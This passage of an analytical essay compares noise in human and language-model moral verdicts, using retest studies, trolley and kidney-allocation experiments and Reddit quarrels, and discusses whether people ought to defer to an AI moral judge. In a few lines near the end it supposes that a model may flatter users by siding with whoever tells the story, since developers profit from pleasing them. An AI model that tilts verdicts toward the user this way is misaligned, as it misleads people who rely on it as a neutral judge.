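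People gave a different rating 49% of the time, and the average change was almost two points. In 14% of cases they switched sides, from saying the agent should kill to saying he should not, or the reverse. In another 11% of cases they moved onto or off the midpoint. Over the six dilemmas, 54% of participants switched sides at least once.

These figures allow a rough noise audit. If a rating is a stable view plus independent occasion noise, the correlation between the two sessions on one dilemma is

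$$r = \frac{\text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2}{\text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2}$$

The average correlation was 0.66, so about a third of the variance between people's ratings was occasion noise. Estimated from the size of the changes, squared occasion noise was about 1.3 on the seven-point scale, and squared system noise was about 3.8.

Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, and that variation would not count as noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this with a third session, a week after the second. A change based on reasons should last, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. This is only weak evidence that the changes lacked good reasons, because people whose views are close to the midpoint tend to change their ratings often, with or without reasons. The participants' own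 reports are more informative. Only 16% said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and these participants accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had earlier retested 122 adults. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's summary, they asked for yes/no verdicts on five sacrificial dilemmas, waited at least eight days, and also found a correlation of 0.66. They concluded that people are robustly consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong regard their own result as a replication, but the two correlations measure different things. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's *average* over the five dilemmas, and averaging cancels some of the noise:

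$$r_{\text{average}} = \frac{\text{level}^2 + \text{pattern}^2/5}{\text{level}^2 + \text{pattern}^2/5 + \text{occasion}^2/5}$$

If level and pattern noise were equally large, a correlation of 0.66 between averages would correspond to only about 0.39 for a single dilemma. People can therefore keep their place on a scale from rule-keeping to rule-breaking while their individual verdicts change considerably, which matters to someone who asks a friend about one quarrel and so relies on a single verdict.

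Two studies of kidney allocation repeated the same choices more often. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of its two experiments had 52 participants. People gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time on three easy choices and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Allowing for differences between participants, two answers from the same person to the same controversial choice differed about 19% of the time.

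The inconsistency does not seem to come mainly from carelessness. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, and they changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. Models are also least consistent on close cases. But even the slower answers typically took only eight seconds, so people who think about a moral question for longer may be more consistent than these figures suggest.

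Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time, most often when the choices involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to consider fewer of the patients' features in later sessions, while others varied without clear direction. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the analysis kept only those who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions, so these were relatively careful respondents.

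For everyday quarrels, the nearest thing to a retest comes from Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They asked 2,159 people for a verdict and a confidence rating on two Reddit dilemmas each, then asked again in the same sitting. In the control group, which only did a short sorting task in between, 5.3% of the second answers had a different verdict or lower confidence, so at most 5.3% had a different verdict. But these people had given their first answers only minutes earlier and could easily remember them.

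### Order effects among professional philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they then looked for conditions under which expertise would reduce this effect, testing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

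Participants rated two actions on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was flipping a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people to one. The other was pushing a hiker into its path or, in some versions, dropping someone through a trapdoor. Flipping the switch averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two actions the same rating when the switch came first, and 56% when it came second. This swing was larger than among the other philosophers, but with only 99 specialists, that difference could be due to chance.

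Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to reflect on each case and consider other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effects were no smaller. Philosophers were also sensitive to wording. When two disaster programmes were described by how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the riskier one, compared with 32% when the programmes were described by how many would be saved.

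Different people saw each order, so the averages do not show how many individuals would have changed their verdicts. The average could shift by one point because everyone moved one point or because a third moved three, and movements in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that such designs cannot by themselves measure the extent of framing effects, and that researchers also need to give both versions to the same people.

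A model that receives each case in a fresh request has no earlier case to influence it, so this kind of order effect can arise only when someone raises several cases in one conversation. But people were much steadier than most of the models in Cheung and colleagues' study when "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, so neither people nor models are steadier under every irrelevant change.

### Disagreement between people on everyday dilemmas

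In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three human annotators judged which action was preferable in 100 everyday dilemmas, with the consequences written out for them. Each pair chose the same action 65% to 69% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 to 0.38. The three agreed almost perfectly on a factual question about the same dilemmas, whether the person described would benefit (0.92 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters). They evidently understood the situations the same way but disagreed about what was right. With only three annotators, the level of agreement might be different in another group.

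*Scruples* (2020) collected community verdicts on 32,000 real-life anecdotes and also asked people which of two briefly described actions was worse. In one pair, all five annotators said that ordering the most food when someone else was paying was worse than threatening a person who was harassing the speaker at a poker table. In another pair, which was no harder to understand, they split over whether being hurt by a friend's abortion was worse than making a roommate pay for shared food.

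Reddit's forum supplies far more verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives each of 22,451 posts a consensus level, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. The disagreement rate for two commenters picked at random can be calculated in the same way as for two runs of one model. It is 18% when a tenth of commenters dissent and 50% when they split evenly. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) call a post controversial if between a third and two-thirds of the weighted verdicts condemn the narrator. Two commenters on such a post would disagree at least 44% of the time.

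The forum's commenters are not a representative sample of human judges. Yudkin and colleagues note that 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29. Commenters can also read other people's verdicts before giving their own, which probably affects what they write. When Chen and colleagues told people how the forum had split on a dilemma, the share who changed their verdict or lost confidence rose from 5.3% to 15.9%.

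### Which comparisons are fair

Retesting one person corresponds to rerunning one model, because both measure occasion noise. Disagreement between two people corresponds to disagreement between two models. Comparing a model's reruns with disagreement between two people makes the model look far too steady, because disagreement between people also includes level and pattern noise.

| Comparison | People: share that disagree | Models: share that disagree |
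|---|---|---|
| Same judge twice, philosophers' dilemmas | about 16% (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 1% to 14% (Huang) |
| Same judge twice, everyday quarrels | at most 5.3%, minutes apart (Chen and colleagues) | about 3% to 9% (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) |
| Two judges, everyday dilemmas | 31% to 35% (*Moral Safety in LLMs*) | 23% to 37% (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) |

The first human figure is slightly higher than 14% because it excludes pairs with either rating at the midpoint, which Huang's two-option prompts did not offer. On this measure, two of the three models were much steadier than people, and the third, GPT-5.6-Luna, was about as steady as people. The models and people judged the same type of dilemma, but mostly different dilemmas.

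The gap between people and models is larger for ratings. When the ratings in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study are rescaled to run from −1 to +1, like Huang's stances, their squared occasion noise is about 0.14, compared with at most about 0.01 for the models. Level and pattern noise together come to about 0.28 for the people and 0.084 for the ten models. The models' figures are averages over many question forms, so they exclude variation due to wording. Including it would bring the models only slightly closer to the people.

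Memory and small changes in the material distort measures of human occasion noise in opposite directions, and the two effects need not cancel out. Memory makes people look steadier than they are, because someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it just to be consistent. A fresh run of a model has no access to earlier runs. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names, and the kidney studies shuffled the patients and their features, so some of the human "occasion noise" may be a response to the presentation. The models received exactly the same text each time.

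The everyday figures are harder to compare. Chen and colleagues deliberately included many posts that divided opinion and allowed two verdicts, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models chose among five and mostly judged clearer quarrels. The very short interval in Chen and colleagues' study also makes the human figure look good. The last row doesn't show that people and models disagree equally often, because two judges have more ways to differ when there are five possible verdicts, and the models' kappas (0.32 to 0.62) were mostly higher than the annotators'.

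On the three controversial choices in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, two answers from different people differed about 46% of the time, and two answers from the same person differed about 19% of the time. Stable differences between people therefore accounted for just under three-fifths of the disagreement, whereas stable differences between models accounted for roughly four-fifths of theirs on Reddit quarrels. When two friends give conflicting advice, it is thus more likely than with two models that one of them would answer differently next week.

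All these comparisons combine results from separate studies. Cheung, Hosseini, Sauter and their colleagues each gave people and models some of the same dilemmas, but none reports retesting the people, so their results cannot separate occasion noise from stable differences between people. None of the retests of people described above included a language model.

### Replacing many judges with one

If a thousand people ask the same model about their quarrels, instead of each asking a different friend, one judge replaces a thousand. Level and pattern noise between judges then fall to zero, however good or bad the model's verdicts are, because there is no second judge. The same would have happened if one of the federal judges from the 1981 study had sentenced every offender in the country, and that judge's view of robbery and fraud would have applied to every robber and fraudster.

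In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's ratings, the squared system noise was 3.8, of which about 2.5 came from stable differences between people and 1.3 was occasion noise. If one participant picked at random gave all the verdicts on a dilemma, the scatter would fall to 1.3. But the expected squared distance between a verdict and the average person's view would still be 3.8, because that participant's own deviation would become an error shared by every verdict.

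Suppose a thousand people have the same sort of quarrel, none of them is at fault, and 70% of human judges would recognise this. If each person asks a different human judge, about 300 will be wrongly blamed. If they all ask one model that always gives the same verdict on such quarrels, it will wrongly blame either all of them or none. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, the expected number of people wrongly blamed is also 300.

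If human judges err independently, a second human opinion would clear about 210 of the 300 people who were wrongly blamed, whereas asking the same model again would clear none of them. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that disagreement between human judges also helps people recognize a close case. They lose that signal when everyone gets the same answer.

A single model can still be the better choice. Noise adds to total error just as bias does, and human system noise is large, so a model could have a larger stable error than the average verdict of all people and still be closer to the truth than a typical friend. Checking whether it is closer requires a standard of correctness, which none of these retests provides.

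In practice, people use several models. If users were split equally among three, two users picked at random would have different judges two thirds of the time, so some level and pattern noise would remain. Users would also describe their disputes in different words, which can change the verdict. But when a developer updates one of the three models, a third of all users get a new judge on the same day.

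## Which kind of noise threatens deference to an AI judge

Some of the earlier arithmetic assumed that moral questions have right answers. A model can be two points too harsh on the woman who quarrelled with her sister only if there is some rating she deserves, and many philosophers doubt that there is. The 2021 book calculates total error by adding the square of bias to the square of noise. But Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's caveat that this equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because error depends on a true value and is much harder to define for them. Without knowing the true value, nobody can show that reducing noise brings moral verdicts closer to it. The scatter might then be harmless diversity rather than a reason to distrust any of the judges.

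### Noise without a correct answer

The measurement survives this objection, since an audit needs only several verdicts on the same case. But calling the scatter "unwanted" needs a defence.

One defence is that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose two women describe the same quarrel in the same words, and a model blames one and clears the other. No difference between their cases explains the verdicts, so the first woman has a complaint even if both verdicts were reasonable. Chance isn't always unfair. In the kidney scenarios, the models' answers mostly favoured choosing between the patients at random, and many people would accept that, because only one patient can have the kidney and a lottery gives both the same chance. But a model can clear both women, so it has no need for a lottery. A verdict of fault is also a claim about what someone did, and a random draw is no evidence for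 it.

People who accept this principle can still disagree about how much of the variation in verdicts is unwanted. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath says in Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath* that moral questions have objectively correct answers. On her view, if two models give conflicting verdicts on the same quarrel, at least one is wrong. A relativist, who thinks that the truth of a moral claim depends on the values of whoever makes it, could accept both verdicts if the models had learned different values. But a relativist can't accept conflicting verdicts from one model on the same text, because whatever values the model has are the same in every run. So occasion noise is unwanted on nearly every view of morality, while level and pattern noise are unwanted only on some.

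*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) takes a position in between. It surveys 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models, of which 52 scored the models against a reference answer and 28 checked whether their verdicts were consistent. It argues that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. A model therefore usually has no single correct verdict to match, although some verdicts are still clearly unreasonable.

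They also reject the usual substitute for a correct answer, the combined opinion of a group of people. That opinion can be inconsistent even when each person's is consistent. Suppose three people discuss whether the woman wronged her sister by keeping some money. The first thinks she did, because the money was a loan and she refused to give it back. The second agrees that it was a loan but thinks she never refused. The third thinks she refused but that the money was a gift. Most of them believe that it was a loan and that she refused to give it back, yet most also believe she did nothing wrong. The average of a panel of models is no better as a standard of correctness, because a model's distance from it shows only how unusual the model is.

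### One model, one institution, several apps

The same component of noise affects people differently depending on how many judges they use and who chose them.

| | Person who always asks one model | Institution that uses one model for all its cases | Public served by several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion noise | She can find it by asking again | The institution can find it by rerunning cases; the people it judges usually cannot | Anyone can find it by asking again |
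| Level noise | A fixed tilt that she cannot see | The same tilt for everyone, which the institution can find by testing other models | Scatter between users, which shows when someone compares the apps on many cases |
| Pattern noise | A fixed tilt on some kinds of case, which she cannot see | The same tilt for or against the same kinds of people | Scatter between users, which shows as a conflict with no sign of which app is unusual |

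A person who always asks the same model about a quarrel won't see level or pattern noise as variation in its verdicts, because both are constant for that model and that quarrel. Only occasion noise makes the verdict change from one run to the next.

In the invented example, Model A rated the white lie 1 and 3, and the case mean was 4. The average squared distance between these ratings and the case mean is 5. Of this, 1 comes from the difference between the two runs and 4 from Model A being two points milder than the panel on average. Rerunning the model can remove the 1 but not the 4. Model A also rates a white lie no worse than a forgotten birthday, while the three models on average rate the lie twice as bad as the birthday. A researcher comparing the models would call these differences noise, but for someone who uses only Model A they are a fixed bias.

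An institution that uses one model for every case, such as a housing association that sorts tenants' complaints, applies the same biases to everyone. Level and pattern noise therefore don't make it treat like cases differently, as they would with a staff of twenty who had different standards, but occasion noise still can. If the model blames the tenant in 60% of runs on a close case, two tenants with identical cases will get different verdicts 48% of the time. A majority vote of eleven runs reduces this only to 37%. The association could also store its first verdict and apply it to every later identical case. This would treat the tenants equally, but a single random draw would have decided the verdict for all of them.

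When the public uses several models, level and pattern differences become scatter again. A quarrel also has two sides. If the woman asks Model A and her sister asks Model C, they may get verdicts that cannot both be right, and each may believe that a neutral judge has settled the matter. (One model could have the same effect if it sides with whoever tells the story.)

### What would justify deference

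McGrath calls deference *impure* when the other person knows more facts. A student who defers to a history professor about which Nazi was the worst relies on the professor's knowledge of history. Deference is *pure* when both people know the same facts and one relies on the other's moral judgment. In her example, a man has looked into factory farming and eating meat seems fine to him, but he believes it is wrong because his wife told him so. This seems odd, whereas turning left because she has a better sense of direction does not.

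The woman who quarrelled with her sister is in a better position than this man. McGrath mentions Montaigne's advice that someone in a quarrel should ask a passing stranger to judge it, because her own stake stops her from judging well. This advice also weakens the idea that noise alone rules out deference. A stranger picked at random has all the level, pattern and occasion noise of human judges, and is useful only because he has nothing to gain. A language model has no stake in the quarrel either, but it has heard only one side, and its developer profits from pleasing the user.

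David Enoch makes a stronger case for deference in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Noise matters to this argument because it affects how often the adviser is right.

Suppose the woman would judge close cases correctly 60% of the time on her own. The model in the earlier example favours the right verdict on 70% of close cases, but a single run is right only 54% of the time, while a majority vote over many runs would be right about 70% of the time. By Enoch's argument, she should defer to the majority vote but not to a single run.

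Stable differences between models weaken the argument less. If the majority verdicts of three apps are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time and she can't tell which app is which, choosing one at random still gives her a 70% chance of the right verdict. She doesn't need to know which app is best, as long as she has reason to think that the apps are, on average, right more often than she is.

McGrath explains why these invented percentages are hard to replace with real ones. She told Pierson and Gibert that anyone can check a weather app by going outside, and can check a cobbler by wearing the shoes. There is no comparable way to check whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, or Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, is the more reliable moral judge, because anyone who compares them has to use her own moral judgment. McGrath says there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant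 controversy", in a passage quoted in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014). Pierson points out that people with poor moral judgment will therefore tend to choose experts who share their mistakes, whereas someone with no sense of direction can still tell who has one.

McGrath considers this a difference of degree, because moral judges do get some feedback. Unrest in a society, for example, is some evidence of injustice. A person may also find that, after further reflection and experience, she has usually come to share another person's view on questions where they once disagreed. She then has some reason to trust that person on the questions where they still disagree.

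A user could keep this sort of record for a model, but noise would affect how useful it is. If she logs only single runs, the record will partly reflect chance, so on close cases she should log the majority verdict from several runs. A difference in overall severity would show up in quarrels of every kind, so she could learn about it from any of them. Reactions to particular cases would be harder to detect, because a model that has proved wise about money may have a strange view of broken promises, and she couldn't learn this from its record on money.

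### Occasion noise and the lack of a settled view

If a model outputs a verdict against the woman in half its runs and in her favor in the other half, it has no view for her to adopt. If she follows one of these verdicts, she is acting on a random draw, though she may believe she is deferring to a judge.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* that people do act on such answers. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several fresh conversations whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. Krügel and colleagues kept three of each and showed each participant one of the six. The participant then judged either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem.

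Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable if the advice had argued for it, and in the bridge dilemma the advice even reversed the majority judgment. The effect was about the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". When asked, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without advice, but only 67% said this of the other participants. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the judgments that people thought they would have made without it should have been similar in both groups, but they still differed according to the advice.

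The prompts varied in wording, so the contradictory answers may reflect that as well as occasion noise. The analysis also covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. It probably overstates the effect on people in general, since someone who did not take in the advice is less likely to follow it. No group judged the dilemmas without advice, so the experiment can't show how far each argument moved people from their original views. But the influence does not seem limited to trolley problems. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in which ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as expert advice did, though some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were resistant.

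These results also weaken McGrath's track-record test. If people come to agree with whichever answer they saw, their agreement is poor evidence that the adviser was right. A user could reduce this problem by writing down her own verdict before asking the model, then returning to the case months later without rereading the advice.

Philosophical work on disagreement offers a way to think about conflicting runs. Philosophers ask what someone should believe when an *epistemic peer*, a person with equal ability and the same evidence, reaches the opposite conclusion. Adam Elga and David Christensen both argued in 2007 for giving the peer's opinion about as much weight as one's own, a position now called the Equal Weight View. In Christensen's example, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. If one gets $43 and the other $45, each should become much less confident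 in their answer.

Elga noted that the view has less force in moral disputes such as the one about abortion, because the two sides usually disagree about so many related questions that neither regards the other as a peer. That doesn't apply to two runs of one model, which have the same training and the same text to judge, so there is no reason to trust one over the other. If repeated runs split evenly, the woman should suspend judgment about which verdict the model favours, but if they split nine to one, she can be fairly confident about it. The runs share every bias, however, so their agreement can't confirm that the verdict is right.

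Of the three kinds, occasion noise is also the easiest for her to deal with, because she only has to ask again. On most of the Reddit quarrels, even the least consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs. If the verdicts differ, she can tell that the case is close, and she has arguments from both sides, which Krügel and colleagues recommend that users ask for. But if the app runs at temperature zero or returns a stored answer, a close case looks the same as a clear one.

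### Level noise and the choice of model

People choose an app because it is cheap or came with their phone, and neither is a reason for them to face a stricter judge. In a close case, the difference in strictness can decide whether the woman apologises to her sister or waits for an apology. If she defers to the app, her choice of app can settle a moral question, even though she chose it for unrelated reasons.

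A difference in overall severity is at least simple to describe. If an audit shows that Model A rates conduct one point more mildly than other models on average, a user can add a point to its ratings. She can't adjust a yes/no verdict this way, but she can use the direction of the difference. In the ten-case example where one model was simply stricter, both models condemned the same three people and cleared another three. Only the strict model condemned the other four. A user who knows that her model is lenient can therefore take its condemnations seriously and treat its acquittals with more caution.

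Adding a point assumes that the average model is right about how strict to be, which no audit can establish. The correction may also go out of date. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A developer would have to publish new figures with every version, and users would have to notice them.

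An institution is in a better position because it can choose how severe to be. It can ask the model for a rating and decide in advance how high the rating must be before it treats a tenant as at fault, much as a legal system sets a standard of proof. A tenant who thinks the threshold is too low can argue with the people who set it. People have much less reason to distrust a judge for its level noise once someone has measured the noise, disclosed it and taken responsibility for it.

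### Pattern noise and the unusual verdict

A model with an unusual reaction to one kind of case will give the same verdict in every run and can support it with coherent arguments. Repeating the question makes such a verdict look better founded. Someone who asked only Gemini 3 Flash about the Rwanda dilemma would have had no sign of how far its verdict was from those of the other nine models.

Pattern noise is the most serious of the three for a person who always asks one model. She can't see it, and asking again won't remove it. No general correction works either, even if she knows the model's overall severity, because the model's deviations on particular cases average out to zero. Pattern noise was also the largest component in the rough split of Huang's ratings.

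But an unusual verdict may be the right one. McGrath cites Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who were ahead of their time on the treatment of animals and the position of women, respectively. A noise audit of moral judges in their day would have recorded these verdicts as large deviations, and averaging the panel's verdicts would have hidden them. McGrath also explains why such people have trouble persuading others. When many otherwise good people take part in a practice, that is some evidence that the practice is not wrong, even if it is wrong.

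Disagreement between models resembles the deep moral disagreements that Cosker-Rowland (2017) finds particularly troubling, those between people who are roughly epistemic equals and equally well informed about the relevant non-moral facts. Two models that read the same account have the same information, though they may infer different motives from it. McGrath, following Henry Sidgwick, holds that disagreement undermines a belief when one has no more reason to suspect error in the other mind than in one's own. The woman with two conflicting apps usually has no more reason to suspect one than the other. According to Sherman, Christensen would say that such disagreement puts people in "benighted conditions", where they cannot trust their own judgment.

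Sherman replies that people can have reasons to suspect one side of a dispute even if they can't identify moral experts. McGrath herself accepts that abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade distorted their opponents' judgment. A similar argument may apply to models, because developers profit when users enjoy the conversation. If one app clears the woman and the other blames her, she has some reason to be more suspicious of the one that takes her side. This argument won't help with deviations unrelated to flattery, such as an unusual view about endowments.

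Counting models is not a safe solution either. Sherman tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, while a 2014 Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans considered it wrong. If he had to treat every respondent as a peer, he would have to become highly confident of the opposite view. Someone who finds that nine models disagree with one would face similar pressure to side with the nine, even though the nine may have learned their view from the same texts.

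Snoswell and colleagues suggest judging a model by its reasoning as well as its verdicts. They propose that a reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar situations consistently, and makes reasonable mistakes. Pattern noise that met these criteria would be closer to reasonable disagreement than to error.

A researcher can test whether a model's verdicts are consistent with its stated reasons. Suppose a model blames the woman because she raised the matter in front of her sister's children. The researcher can move the quarrel to an empty room to see whether the blame disappears, then add children to a different quarrel to see whether it returns. If the verdicts follow the stated reason from case to case, the model is applying something like a principle; otherwise, the explanation has little to do with the verdict.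 Of the 69 papers in the survey, 27 assessed the quality of models' reasoning, but none tested whether the verdicts were based on the stated reasons. We therefore don't yet know how much of the measured pattern noise reflects principles.

### Deference to a judge without noise

Some philosophers, the best known being Alison Hills, would object to moral deference even if the judge had no noise. Her *Moral Testimony* (2013) discusses several possible reasons not to rely on other people's moral claims, including that doing so may damage one's character and that one should use "moral understanding" instead. According to Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Hills takes this understanding to be a set of abilities, such as giving and following moral explanations and drawing conclusions from them. In a passage quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Hills contrasts a virtuous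 person, who is "her own moral compass", with someone who merely has access to one. A perfect AI judge would give the woman access to a compass. She might apologise when she should without understanding what she did wrong, and she would need to ask again after the next quarrel.

McGrath explains the oddness similarly. In an August 2026 talk, *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, she used cases about artificial moral advisers to argue that pure deference leaves people unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, argue instead that moral deference looks suspicious because it usually means deferring to an equal. They compare it to asking someone at the same window what the weather is like.

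If the trouble with deference is that the adviser is only an equal, a model demonstrably better than its users would remove it, and reducing noise could help produce one. If the trouble is a lack of understanding, no improvement in the verdicts will be enough. Sliwa considers Hills's account of understanding too narrow. In her view, understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and it can depend on first-hand experience. The woman, for example, has years of experience with her sister that she could never fit into a prompt.

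Howell argues in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that it might always be better to reach a moral truth by oneself, but that it is almost always right to defer when doing so is too burdensome, because not deferring risks acting wrongly. This fits Enoch's argument, and it gives the woman most reason to defer when she has to act soon, her own stake clouds her judgment, and the verdict stays the same across runs and across reasonably independent models. When the runs or the models disagree, the argument from risk gives her much less reason to defer. She then has arguments for both verdicts and can use them to work out for herself what she owes her sister.
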